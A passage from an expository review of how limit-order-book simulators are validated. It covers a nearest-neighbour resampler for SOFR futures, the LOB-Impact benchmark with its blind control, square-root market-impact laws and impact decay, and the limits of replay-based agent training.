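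Giegrich and colleagues studied three-month futures on SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing overnight against US Treasury securities. More than five million of these contracts trade on an average day at CME, the Chicago exchange. The researchers used CME data from January 2022 to January 2024 and kept eight busy hours of each day. They pooled four contracts with different expiry dates because all four depend on the same rate. They took a snapshot every 250 events, recording the price, the volume available at five bid and five ask prices, and the trades since the previous snapshot. Pairing each snapshot with the next gave about 12 million transitions.

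The distance between two books is the Euclidean distance between their ten volumes. With $K = 20$ and paths of 60 steps, which cover 15,000 order-book events, one starting book can lead to as many as $20^{60}$ paths. To test the simulator on data it hadn't used, the researchers set aside 20% of the log for starting books and real paths, and resampled only from the other 80%. The held-out part comes mostly from one of the four contracts, and its books are slightly fuller on average than those in the rest of the log, so the test included a small shift in the data.

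### How an order changes the path

The simulator applies the agent's orders to the current book and then searches for books like the changed one. Within a step, cancellations come first, then the market order, then new limit orders, which makes the agent less likely to trade with itself. The orders move the simulated price only by leading the search to different records, so the size of the effect depends on how well the shape of a book predicts the next price change. A common summary of that shape is the imbalance,

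$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{bid}} - V_{\text{ask}}}{V_{\text{bid}} + V_{\text{ask}}},$$

where $V_{\text{bid}}$ and $V_{\text{ask}}$ are the volumes at the best bid and the best ask. Suppose each holds 100 contracts and the agent sells 60. That leaves 40 at the bid, and the imbalance goes from 0 to −0.43. Suppose also that in the log, balanced books came before rises and falls equally often, while books with an imbalance near −0.43 came before a one-tick fall in 20% of cases and a one-tick rise in 5%. The agent's sale then lowers the expected price by 0.15 ticks. If the book is balanced again by each following step, 30 such sales lower it by 4.5 ticks.

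Small orders may have little effect on the matching. The distance counts a difference of 100 contracts at the fifth-best bid as heavily as one at the best bid, although the best prices matter far more for the next price change. If the nearest recorded books typically differ from the current one by 500 contracts at deeper levels, taking 60 from the best bid will hardly change which 20 records the search returns. Giegrich and colleagues suggest a distance that gives more weight to the best prices as one alternative, and consider how best to compare order books an open research question.

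### Likeness to the real market

To measure likeness, Giegrich and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a quantity such as the return after ten steps, let $F_1(x)$ be the share of simulated values at or below $x$ and $F_2(x)$ the share of real ones. The distance is the largest gap between the two,

$$\max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|,$$

which is 0 if the two samples have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. They compared 1,000 simulated values with 1,000 real ones, and averaged over ten repetitions.

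They ran the same comparison for two other simulators. One is a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to produce realistic data by training against a second network that learns to detect fakes. The other, random replay, strings together transitions drawn from the log regardless of the current order book. The weighted price in the table accounts for the volumes at the best bid and ask, so it can shift before the mid-price moves by a tick.

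| Quantity | Steps | Nearest neighbours | Adversarial network | Random replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume at the best bid | 1 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Imbalance | 1 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Imbalance | 10 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| Imbalance | 30 | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| Imbalance | 60 | 0.038 | 0.077 | 0.042 |
| Mid-price return | 1 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.048 |
| Mid-price return | 10 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
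| Mid-price return | 60 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.184 |
| Weighted-price return | 1 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.258 |
| Weighted-price return | 60 | 0.059 | 0.106 | 0.193 |

The resampler did best on nearly every measure. For the weighted return after 30 steps, the paper lists 0.010 for the network and 0.056 for the resampler, but the 0.010 is probably a misprint, since the network scored 0.091 after 10 steps and 0.106 after 60. Two independent samples of 1,000 from the same continuous distribution would be about 0.039 apart on average, so several of the resampler's scores are about as good as this test can measure. Some are below 0.039, probably because the real and simulated paths start from the same books.

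Random replay did slightly better than the resampler on imbalance after 10 and 30 steps. By then, the starting book has little effect on the imbalance, and a random sample of recorded books will have about the right distribution. Returns are harder to get right because they depend on the order of price changes. In the real market, another move in the same direction is less likely immediately after a price move. Random replay does not preserve this pattern, so its prices wander too far.

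The simulated return paths also look right when plotted. Over 60 steps, the average and most quantiles nearly match those of the real paths, although real prices reach extreme values slightly sooner. A simulator that uses only the current book might well fall short here, since it has no record that a large seller has been active for an hour. After a single step, the average volumes at the ten price levels nearly match the real ones. Changes in volume at different levels are also correlated as they should be, except at the outermost prices.

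Giegrich and colleagues also tested whether the simulator responds to the particular book it starts from, since it could match the distributions without doing so. They paired real and simulated paths with the same starting book and calculated the correlation between their returns. It stayed significantly above zero for about 11,000 events, or 44 steps. With 10,000 pairs, a correlation of only 0.02 would be significant, so the starting book still carries some information at that point, but perhaps very little. In another test, they started from the 5% of books with the fewest buyers relative to sellers, and from the 5% with the most. Real prices fell early on in the first case and rose in the second, and simulated prices followed them closely.

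### Why likeness says little about the response

All of these comparisons run without an agent, so they measure only how well the simulator continues from books that occurred naturally. The agent's influence depends on what would follow a book that the agent has changed. Random replay reproduces the long-run distribution of imbalances as well as the resampler does, even though no order could alter its price path, which doesn't depend on the book. Plain replay resembles the market even more closely because its output is the real record, and *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms that an agent's orders have no impact in it. The paper also reports that the neural simulator that imitates the market better can respond less realistically to orders.

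The test with lopsided starting books comes closest to testing how the market responds to an agent. It establishes that prices tend to fall after books with few buyers, and that the simulator reproduces this. But the researchers selected those books after the fact. Whatever drove the buyers away may also have driven the price down, and that cause would be absent if an agent had instead used up the buyers' orders by selling to them.

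Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, found the same problem in a fitted model. Their baseline simulator picks each event based on the current imbalance and the gap between the best bid and ask. Over the equivalent of 1,000 trading hours in Pfizer shares, it reproduced the mix of events, the average volume and volatility, and the five-minute returns except in the tails. But it handled large orders badly. They write that once such an order is complete, "the book evolves as if nothing happened".

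A tester can look for such faults directly. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) used adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model go wrong) to find which features a neural order-book simulator relied on, then used the results to make it more realistic and robust. Giegrich and colleagues sent their simulator streams of orders and recorded what happened to the price, but they didn't use adversarial attacks.

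### Injected sell and limit orders

In the main experiment, a trader sells a large position in 30 equal market orders, one per step, and then does nothing for the remaining 30 steps. Giegrich and colleagues simulated 5,000 paths for each position size. On average, the price fell while the trader was selling, and it fell further for larger positions. It stayed roughly level after the selling stopped.

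They then asked how the fall grows with the size of the position. Studies of real markets usually find that it grows less than proportionally,

$$\text{price change} \propto \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $P$ is the size of the whole order, $V$ is the market's daily volume, and $\gamma$ is often near 0.5 (the square-root law). Giegrich and colleagues tried different values of $\gamma$ and calculated the correlation between $(P/V)^\gamma$ and the return after 30 steps. It was strongest, at 0.74 in absolute terms, for $\gamma = 0.55$, and significantly weaker for $\gamma = 1$, which would mean a proportional effect. A square-root curve fitted almost as well, with larger errors for larger orders.

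Selling as heavy as that from very large orders is rare in the log, so the search had few good matches, and some paths ended in extreme falls. For the largest positions, the average return was in places below the lower quartile because a minority of extreme paths dominated the average. To limit the effect of these outliers, the researchers analysed only the middle half of outcomes for every position size.

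They also tested limit orders, which add volume to the book instead of removing it. Extra sell orders at the best ask lowered the weighted price and extra buy orders at the best bid raised it, with larger orders having a larger effect. Sell orders at the second-best ask had a smaller effect that didn't always increase with size. Giegrich and colleagues think this makes sense for SOFR futures, where the price rarely moves by more than one tick at a time and traders can reposition after each move.

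These results show that the simulator responds to orders in the right direction, which neither kind of replay could do.

### Does the impact match real markets?

Giegrich and colleagues describe the market impact in their simulator as "in line with the corresponding literature". The main evidence for this is the exponent, which supports the claim less strongly than it appears to.

An exponent describes only the shape of a curve. If every simulated price fall were three times too large, the correlation with $(P/V)^\gamma$ and the best value of $\gamma$ would stay the same, but a trader who used the simulator to estimate costs would get them badly wrong. The exponent also doesn't establish that other traders are responding. Nigmatulin and colleagues found that a fixed rule that shifts a replayed price after each trade can produce a similar exponent.

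Dropping the outer half of outcomes can also change the curve's shape. Suppose a small order always lowers the price by 1 tick, while an order four times as large lowers it by 2 ticks in 80% of paths and by 12 ticks in the other 20%. The larger order's average effect is 4 ticks, so the average effect is proportional to order size, with an exponent of 1. But the middle half of outcomes contains none of the 12-tick falls, so the larger order seems to lower the price by only 2 ticks, and the exponent is 0.5. The paper reports the same pattern for its largest orders, with the average price change below the lower quartile. Leaving out the extreme falls is reasonable if they are artefacts of poor matching, but some may be rare cases where buyers really did disappear, which are the cases a large seller most needs to know about.

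Thin coverage also affects the curve more directly. If no recorded order book is as empty as the one the agent leaves behind, doubling the agent's order makes the search return mostly the same records, and the price falls only a little further. The curve then flattens for lack of data and can look like a square-root law.

The measure of order size also differs from the usual one. Giegrich and colleagues divided by the total volume in the book at the start of the path, rather than by daily volume, because their data mix busy and quiet periods. This partly allows for liquidity, but it also means that the ratio $P/V$ varies even when the order size doesn't. An order for 300 contracts is 10% of a book with 3,000 contracts and 2.5% of one with 12,000. If the price falls twice as far in the thinner book, the two cases lie exactly on a square-root curve, although both orders are the same size. Part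 of the fit may therefore reflect the difference between thin and thick books. The square-root law in the literature uses daily volume, so the exponent of 0.55 here isn't directly comparable with it.

The price stays flat after the selling stops largely because of how the simulator works. Real prices tend to recover part of the way. The simulator adopts a recorded book at each step and carries the price forward only as a running total. Within a few steps of the last sale, the book looks ordinary again and nothing in the state shows that the price used to be higher. In the example with 30 sales, the expected change returns to zero and the price stays 4.5 ticks down. Giegrich and colleagues note that earlier simulators based on adversarial networks behave the same way, but agreement between simulators isn't evidence about the market.

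### Two books with the same shape

The simulator assumes that a book the agent has depleted will evolve like any recorded book of the same shape. A reasonable argument for this is that trading on electronic exchanges is anonymous. According to *Price Impact* (2009), informed trades therefore can't look different from other trades executed in a similar way, so the market must respond to both alike on average. Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud (2017), in *The short-term price impact of trades is universal*, tested this on one asset manager's trades. Using a linear propagator model, they found no significant difference in size or timing between the impact of those trades and that of everyone else's.

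This suggests that other traders would respond to the agent's sale as they would to any other sale. But the volume at the best bid can also run low because buyers cancelled their offers when they expected bad news, and the simulator treats that book as equivalent to one depleted by a sale. Tóth and colleagues also found that after a trade, other participants first trade in the same direction and soon afterwards in the opposite one. What happens next therefore depends on how recently someone traded, which a snapshot of the book doesn't record.

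The book's history can matter in other ways. Noble and colleagues give the example of a queue that has shrunk from 50 orders to five. The remaining orders probably belong to traders with strong convictions, who are less likely to cancel than those who have just joined. Other traders' beliefs about an order also matter. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) examined the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, where some large orders are visible to everyone while they execute, and found that visible orders had a smaller lasting effect on the price than hidden ones. SOFR traders can't see who is selling, but they can still draw conclusions from the pattern of trades.

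Large traders who split their orders, as the simulated agent does, create a further problem. In *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?*, Naviglio, Bormetti and colleagues (2025) fitted models of prices and trades to a month of public data on Amazon and Microsoft shares, then added a simulated large order of 1,000 trades. In the data, sales tend to follow sales. When the added trades could cause further trades in the same direction in the model, the peak price change was about twice as large as when they couldn't, and the price path looked less like those of real large orders.

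Naviglio and colleagues think the models wrongly treat a correlation between sales as if one sale caused the next. In their view, sales follow sales mostly because traders split large orders, and an extra sale by a newcomer doesn't cause those traders to sell more. They cite data from the London Stock Exchange in which the correlation between the directions of successive trades is much stronger when the same exchange member made both.

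A resampler can make this mistake as well. Take the recorded books with an imbalance of −0.43, and suppose that half of them were short of buyers because of a single sale, while in the other half a large seller was partway through an order:

| Why the bid was low | Fell one tick | Rose one tick | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sale, now finished | 12% | 8% | −0.04 |
| A large order still in progress | 28% | 2% | −0.26 |
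| Both kinds together | 20% | 5% | −0.15 |

The simulator can't distinguish books left by single sales from those left partway through a large order, so it lowers the price by 0.15 ticks for each sale the agent makes. When the search matches a book from a large order, the recorded price change includes the effect of another trader's next sales. That trader wouldn't be there, and the simulation already includes the agent's own next sale. If the books left by single sales give the true effect, 30 sales should lower the price by 1.2 ticks, not 4.5.

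These percentages are invented, and the error in the real simulator could be much smaller. It could also be in the opposite direction, since the simulator misses delayed effects that the order book doesn't show. The published results don't show which error is larger. To find out, someone would have to compare the simulation with real large orders. Giegrich and colleagues placed none, and they couldn't use other people's because their data don't track individual orders. As *Order flow and price formation* (2021) explains, measuring the impact of large orders requires data that nobody can infer from public market records. A bank or fund with records of its own SOFR trades could make the comparison.

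### Choosing how much to offer

Giegrich and colleagues also used the simulator to tune a trading strategy. The exercise depends on how CME divides an incoming order among the traders waiting at a price. Many exchanges serve whoever came first. For SOFR futures, CME gives priority only to the order that first set a new best price, and shares out the rest in proportion to size. Leaving the priority order aside, a limit order of size $q_L$ at a price with total volume $V_p$ receives

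$$\left\lfloor \frac{q_M\, q_L}{V_p} \right\rfloor$$

contracts from a market order of size $q_M$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

This rule gives traders a reason to offer more than they want to sell. Suppose others are offering 150 contracts at the best ask, and a buyer arrives for 40. A trader who offers 40 contracts sells 8, and one who offers 50 sells 10. The danger is that a large buyer takes the whole offer and the trader sells too much. In the simulator, a trader who kept an order to buy one contract at the best bid traded almost nothing. To buy about one contract per step in the median case, the trader needed a standing order for 50 to 100.

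The strategy has 40 contracts to sell. At each step, it offers $k$ times its remaining inventory at the best ask. If it sells too many, it offers to buy at the best bid instead, and at the end it closes any remaining position with a market order, which is more expensive. Giegrich and colleagues tried values of $k$ between 0.5 and 2.5. The average cost was around half a tick per contract and was lowest at $k = 1.25$, which means offering 50 contracts when 40 remain. With smaller multipliers, the strategy more often had contracts left over at the end, and with larger ones it more often had to buy some back. With every multiplier, it sold nothing on some paths until the final market order.

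This is probably a safer use of the simulator than estimating the impact of large sales. Forty contracts are few in a market that trades millions a day, so the result depends mainly on how often buyers arrive, which the log records, and how the exchange divides their orders, which its rules determine. The simulator calculates what share of the trades in each matched transition the agent would have received. This assumes that the buyers would have come anyway and that competing sellers wouldn't have offered more contracts in response. The second assumption is more doubtful, because other traders in this market also offer more than they want to sell. Nobody has reported whether a multiplier of 1.25 works best in real trading.

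### A fuller state, and later work

To supply the missing history, Giegrich and colleagues extended the state to 16 features. These are the ten volumes, the mid-price returns over the previous 250, 1,250 and 5,000 events, and the share of trading volume that came from buyers over the previous 250, 2,500 and 12,500 events. Nearest-neighbour search works poorly with so many dimensions, so they first applied principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer combinations that preserve most of the variation. Eight combinations accounted for about 80% of it.

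The extended version came closer to the real market on nine of the 16 measures of similarity. The distance for mid-price returns fell from 0.040 to 0.023 after ten steps, but barely changed after 60, going from 0.053 to 0.054. The addition most relevant to the agent's influence is the buyers' share of volume. If the tester included the agent's own sales in this figure, the search would favour records from periods of heavy selling, and the longest window would include a sale for 50 steps. The simulation could then reproduce some of the agent's delayed influence. Principal component analysis might still discard this information, because it keeps whatever varies most in the log, whether or not that carries the effects of trades.

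For this version, the paper reports only how closely the simulation resembles the real data. Giegrich and colleagues didn't repeat the injected orders, so nobody knows whether the price would recover after the selling stops. Results from a different kind of simulator suggest that it might. Bodor and Carlier (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive*, simulated large orders in a neural order-book model with and without information on recent trade imbalances. Without that information, the price moved in a straight line during the order and then stayed level. When the model included it, the price path curved slightly and about 20% of the move was later reversed, though Bodor and Carlier say they can't verify that figure without data on real large orders.

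For very large orders, Giegrich and colleagues propose combining the resampler with a parametric model wherever the log has too few cases. They would also like to extend the method to shares, for which exchanges usually fill the earliest order first. To simulate a limit order in such a market, a tester has to know how many orders are ahead of it in the queue. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes a system that works out this number from complete exchange records. It places an imaginary order in the recorded queue and counts it as filled once a real trade reaches an order behind it. The system leaves out market impact, so it could supply a resampler with realistic queues but wouldn't improve its simulation of how the market responds to the agent.

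No one appears to have published a later application of the method to order books. The 13 simulators that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested in October 2026 include replayed data, classical statistical models and neural networks, but no nearest-neighbour resampler.

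## Tests that inject orders and measure the response

A tester can check how a simulated market responds to an agent by adding orders, measuring the price change, and comparing it with the effect of large orders in real markets. The LOB-Impact benchmark by Nigmatulin and colleagues is a full procedure for this. Nobody appears to have run it on a nearest-neighbour simulator, but one can work out on paper how such a simulator would perform on much of the benchmark.

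### How real prices respond to large orders

When an institution splits a large order into many small ones, traders call the whole a metaorder and the pieces child orders. On average, the price change over a metaorder follows the square-root law,

$$I(Q) = \sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{0.5},$$

where $Q$ is the size of the metaorder, $V$ the market's daily volume, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, and $Y$ a constant, usually between about 0.5 and 1. With $Y = 0.5$, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 5% of the daily volatility, and one for 4% moves it by 10%. As *The "double" square-root law* (2025) points out, the impact doesn't depend on how long the execution takes.

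The most thorough measurement is in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024). It used exchange records from Tokyo that identify the account behind every order, for all liquid stocks over nearly eight years. Consecutive market orders in the same direction from one account counted as one metaorder. Across 2,299 stock data sets, the exponent averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly gave a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling noise could explain nearly all the variation between stocks. The constant $Y$ averaged 0.84.

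*The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) lists studies that found the same pattern in futures, currencies, options and Bitcoin, and *Market Impact* (2022) gives exponents of 0.5 to 0.6 for futures. But according to *Order flow and price formation*, the impact of orders below about 0.05% of a day's volume is closer to proportional to their size. Researchers still disagree about why the law holds. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects to one derivation for assuming that the average impact is about as large as the random spread of prices. In a random walk without drift, the spread grows while the average stays at zero.

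Once a metaorder ends, the price recovers part of the way. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, followed about 8 million metaorders in US shares from 2007 to 2010. By the close of the same day, 66% of the peak impact remained on average. They fitted the curve

$$R(z) = (1+z)^{0.78} - z^{0.78},$$

where $R$ is the share of the peak that remains. The variable $z$ measures time in execution lengths: it is the volume the market has traded since the metaorder ended, divided by the volume it traded during the metaorder. The curve gives 72% after one execution length, 64% after two and 47% after ten. Over longer periods, market noise makes the level hard to measure. One of their fits has the impact levelling off at a little under half of its first-day value, and another has it disappearing altogether.

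These figures are an imperfect target for a simulator for two reasons. Investors often follow one metaorder with another in the same direction, which hides part of the recovery. An investor may also sell ahead of bad news, and the price then stays down regardless of the sale's own effect. An earlier paper with the same title, *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2014), used the trades of one investment firm to correct for the successive metaorders and remove the price moves that the firm had predicted. According to Bucci and colleagues, about 15% of the impact then remained after 15 days. Orders that a tester injects into a simulator carry no news, so the simulated price should probably recover at least as far as the average real one.

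### The LOB-Impact procedure

The five neural networks in the benchmark generate order-book messages (new orders, cancellations and trades) piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. They were trained only to predict the next piece, so any response to an added order has to come from patterns in the data. The test uses five NASDAQ stocks in January 2026: AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and the games company Electronic Arts. The training data included the first four stocks, but not from that month.

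Nigmatulin and colleagues scale the injected orders to each stock. A child order has the median size of a market order in that stock, and one market order in ten during the execution is the agent's. If a share $\phi$ of all messages are market orders, the simulator has to generate

$$\Delta = \frac{9}{\phi}$$

messages between two child orders, so that nine market orders from others arrive for each one from the agent. For AMD, a child order is 20 shares and the gap is about 400 messages. A metaorder of 100 child orders, which is about the average length in studies of real ones, therefore takes some 40,000 messages.

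In the first phase, the simulator runs with no injected orders. The researchers measure how strongly buys follow buys and how far the price moves, and compare both with the real stock. In the build-up phase, they inject 100 child orders and record the price after each. They then fit the law $I = a\,q^{\delta}$, where $q$ is the amount traded so far as a share of daily volume, and report the exponent $\delta$ and the amplitude $Y$. In the relaxation phase, they inject ten child orders and then let the simulator run for ten times as long without injecting more.

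Every experiment runs once with purchases and once with sales, because simulated prices can drift by themselves. The impact is half the difference between the two price changes,

$$I = \tfrac12\,(I_{\text{buy}} - I_{\text{sell}}).$$

Suppose the price would drift down 5 ticks without the orders, and purchases push it up 8 ticks while sales push it down 8. The price then ends 3 ticks up after the purchases and 13 ticks down after the sales, and half the difference is 8. The drift cancels as long as it is the same in both runs.

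For each stock, the researchers ran 1,024 simulations per direction and phase, spread over 20 trading days. With fewer than five days, the confidence interval was often narrower than with all 20, but it contained the full-sample exponent only 40% to 68% of the time. They also checked the fitting method on data with a known answer. In 500 trials with no impact, it never found a law, and when they added a law with a known exponent, it underestimated the exponent by at most 0.11.

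### The blind control

When an injected order buys up the best offers, the price can rise for two reasons. The cheapest offers are gone, so the next price up is now the best one. Other traders may also react, for example by raising their own prices or buying too. The first effect follows mechanically from the exchange's rules, while the second is the part of the agent's influence that is hard to simulate.

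The blind control separates the generated traders' reaction from the mechanical impact of the orders. The researchers run each build-up twice, from the same starting point and with the same random seed. In the visible run, the injected orders are part of the data from which the network generates the next message. In the blind run, the orders still fill against the simulated book, but the researchers leave them out of both the message history and the book that the network receives. The generated traders carry on as if nobody had placed the orders, so any remaining impact is mechanical. If 100 purchases raise the price by 30 ticks in the visible run and by 2 in the blind run, the reaction accounts for 28. Under the benchmark, a simulator counts as having a reaction of its own if the peak impact in the visible run is at least three times that in the blind run.

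A blind control shows that the simulated traders react, but not whether real traders would react the same way. The benchmark relies on the comparison with real metaorders to test that.

### Results for 13 simulators

Plain replay showed no impact law on any of the five stocks. The fitted amplitude was close to zero, and no exponent fitted better than any other.

The researchers also tested three versions of replay with a fixed price rule. One shifts all later prices whenever an injected order uses up the best price level. The other two move the price after each child order and let some or all of the move fade. No simulated trader reacts in these versions, yet on AMD they gave exponents of 0.73 to 0.81, within the range of the neural networks. A plausible exponent alone is therefore no evidence of a reaction. The exact exponents of these rules are about 0.9 to 1.0, and the fitted values are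 lower because the method underestimates the exponent when the impact is small. The same bias could affect other exponents near 0.5 measured from a weak signal.

The table shows the main results for AMD. The second-to-last column is the impact at the end of the relaxation phase as a share of its peak.

| Simulator | Exponent | Amplitude $Y$ | End ÷ peak | Visible ÷ blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real metaorders | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | – |
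| Plain replay | none | none | – | – |
| Replay, permanent price shift | 0.81 | 1.46 | 0.95 | – |
| Replay, shift that partly fades | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 | – |
| Replay, shift that fades exponentially | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.81 | – |
| Event rates that depend on the book | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.12 | – |
| Neural network S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 | 21 |
| Neural network S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 26 |
| Neural network Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 | 9.5 |
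| Neural network Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 | 5.0 |
| Neural network GDN | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 | 12 |

All five neural networks responded to the orders on all five stocks. In each of the 25 cases, the visible peak was at least three times as large as the blind peak, and in 16 it was more than ten times as large. This is good evidence that a network can learn some reaction to an agent from records that never included the agent.

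However, the reaction was much too strong. Exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and every confidence interval excluded 0.5. On AMD, the amplitude was four to 17 times the usual real value. A full metaorder moved the price by 17 to 70 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with at most 11 in the other simulators. On Electronic Arts, which was not in the training data, the amplitude reached 12 to 50. An agent trained in such a market would probably learn to avoid trades that are quite cheap in reality.

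No network showed a credible recovery either. On AMD, four of the five networks had the price keep moving in the direction of the orders after the orders stopped. The fifth, GDN, ended at 88% of its peak, but its price also drifted by 127 ticks without injected orders, so Nigmatulin and colleagues don't count the fall as a recovery. On Alphabet, two networks ended at 18% and 24% of the peak, again with heavy drift.

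The relaxation test has a fairly narrow scale. The rule with a permanent shift ended at 0.95 on AMD, and the rule with an exponentially fading shift ended at 0.81, because most of each fade happens before the next child order arrives. None of the networks passed, even though the benchmark's pass mark is the exponentially fading rule's score, which is much easier to reach than the level in real markets, where half of the shift remains.

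The researchers tentatively blame the networks' short memory. Three of the networks take in 500 messages at a time and two take in 4,000, while an AMD metaorder lasts for 40,000. By the time the order ends, the input no longer includes the price from before it began. The longer windows made no clear difference, but they are only a tenth of the required length.

Likeness to real data poorly predicted how realistically a simulator responded to orders. On Microsoft, Mamba3-4k's messages resembled the real ones most closely, but its exponent of 0.86 was the furthest from 0.5 among the five networks. S5-120M had the second-worst likeness score and the best exponent, 0.63. Across all the simulators, the correlation between the likeness and response rankings was −0.71 on Microsoft and 0.54 on Alphabet, so choosing a simulator by its likeness score could give a better or a worse response to orders,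 depending on the stock.

All these figures come from one month, one exchange, one participation rate and one size of child order, and the exponent depends on these choices.

### The same tests on a nearest-neighbour simulator

In a blind run of the order-book simulator by Giegrich and colleagues, the agent's order would still fill against the current book and the agent would receive the usual payment, but the nearest-neighbour search would use the book as it was before the order. The next book and the price change would come from that earlier book's match, so with the same random choices, the price path would be identical to one without an agent.

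The blind impact would therefore be zero, and any visible impact would pass the test. But the visible impact may not all come from other traders' reactions. The simulator replaces the entire book every 250 events, so a gap that the agent leaves in the book can't persist mechanically the way it does in LOB-Impact. Each recorded transition already combines the mechanical effect of a thin book with whatever traders did next, and the blind run removes both.

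Giegrich and colleagues suggest an event-by-event version as future work, which would allow a proper separation. The tester could keep two order books, one with the agent's trades and one without. In the blind run, the search would use the book without them to choose the next recorded event, and the simulator would apply that event to both. Gaps in the agent's book would then last until ordinary orders filled them. This version would also produce the individual messages that LOB-Impact requires.

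Even then, the control would not detect a reaction that the simulator has inferred wrongly. In the earlier example of 30 sales, the simulated price fell by 4.5 ticks instead of 1.2, because half of the matching books came from times when another large seller was active. A blind run gives zero in that example, so a tester would attribute all 4.5 ticks to the market's reaction.

Two other parts of the benchmark would be easy to add. The SOFR test of market orders used only sales. Average returns without an agent were close to zero, so drift is probably a minor problem, but matching purchases would show whether the simulator responds equally in both directions. The tester could also calculate $Y$ from daily volume and volatility to check whether the simulated price falls are the right size.

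The flat prices after selling would fail the relaxation test. Giegrich and colleagues sold for 30 steps and then followed the price for another 30, or one execution length. If SOFR futures behaved like US shares, 28% of the fall should have reversed by then. With 5,000 paths, chance is unlikely to have hidden a recovery of that size. The recovery would exceed three standard errors if the average fall was more than about 0.15 standard deviations of a single path's price change over the 30 steps after selling. If impact decayed as it does in US shares, a flat price would overstate the remaining impact by about 40% after one execution length and show more than twice the true amount after ten.

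These reference values come largely from shares, so the flat prices are probably a fault, but this is not proven. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) assembled artificial metaorders from public trades in EuroStoxx futures and found the same kind of decay as Bucci and colleagues, but those futures are on a share index rather than interest rates. Nobody has published a recovery curve for SOFR futures that could serve as a target.

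The error matters more for an agent that sells and later buys back than for one that sells once and leaves, which has already received its money when the recovery begins. An agent that buys back could do so at the depressed price in the simulator, but in a real market part of the fall would probably have reversed by then. A simulator whose prices stay flat after the fall is therefore unreliable for comparing strategies that involve buying back.

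### Small orders as a defence of replay

Some researchers still train and test trading agents on replayed markets in which nobody reacts, usually arguing that the agent's orders are too small to move the market. Noble and colleagues warn that a simulator overstates profits and understates risk if it doesn't respond to its user's trades, so it matters how small the orders must be for that argument to hold.

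The square-root law weakens this defence, because an order 100 times smaller still has a tenth of the impact. In a market with a daily volatility of 3% and $Y = 0.5$, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by 15 basis points, and one for 0.1% moves it by 4.7. An order for 0.01% would move it by 1.5 basis points if the law still applied, or by about 0.5 if impact is proportional to size below 0.1%. Impact also depends on the size of the whole metaorder, so an agent that sells tiny amounts all day counts as a large seller.

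Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, call it "a common simplification" to assume that small orders have negligible permanent impact. They trained agents to sell 20 units of Bitcoin within about 50 minutes, using replayed order books from the Binance exchange. Each sale fills at the recorded prices, but the next book in the data then appears unchanged. The order isn't small for this market, where the ten best bid levels together held a median of 20.9 units and held less than 20 in 46% of the five-minute periods.

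Selling everything at once still cost only 0.21 basis points on average, and selling in equal parts cost 0.39. After the researchers changed how the agents explored during training, one type of agent reduced the average cost to 0.01 basis points, so it sold at practically the price from before it started trading. Ardaiz and colleagues say this is possible only because the replay gives no feedback, and they don't present it as evidence that the agents would work in a real market. A market impact of even half a basis point would be larger than the cost of either simple strategy.

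*Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) has a better case for treating its orders as small. The thesis trains market makers, which quote prices to buy and to sell and try to earn the difference, on five-minute Bitcoin contracts from the prediction market Polymarket. The agents mostly quote one unit at a time, and the new agent designs hold at most four units. A matching engine processes the agents' orders together with the recorded messages, so an agent can trade with recorded orders, but the recorded traders never change their behaviour. Lejmi says so and treats this as equivalent to assuming negligible price impact.

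For a market maker, the two assumptions are not quite the same. If an agent offers to buy one unit at a slightly higher price than everyone else, competitors may match or beat the offer, and the agent may then trade less often or only when the price is about to turn against it. This can happen even if the agent's trades never move the price. Order size is therefore a poor guide to how strongly other market makers will respond.

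Lejmi partly addresses this by training a second agent in the same market, which has its own orders to execute and adapts to the market maker's quotes. Its behaviour comes from its training objective, and the log does not show whether real Polymarket traders would respond similarly. No market maker had a positive average result in the regular tests on unseen markets, so Lejmi claims no profit that could have been inflated by assuming other traders do not react. The ranking of the designs could still depend on that assumption, because some quote far more often than others and would give competitors more to react to.

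## Comparison with randomised trials

A randomised trial is the strongest check on a simulator built from logs, because it provides a real outcome to compare with the simulated one. Suppose a video service randomly assigns each viewer to one of several algorithms, so that each algorithm's viewers have equally good connections on average. A tester can simulate algorithm A on the log of viewers who got algorithm B, then compare the result with what A's viewers experienced. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the simulator is wrong. The trial records how the environment really responded to A, so the tester doesn't have to write that response or rely on a general law to predict it. The comparison works only for groups, because nobody can observe how one viewer's session would have gone under the other algorithm.

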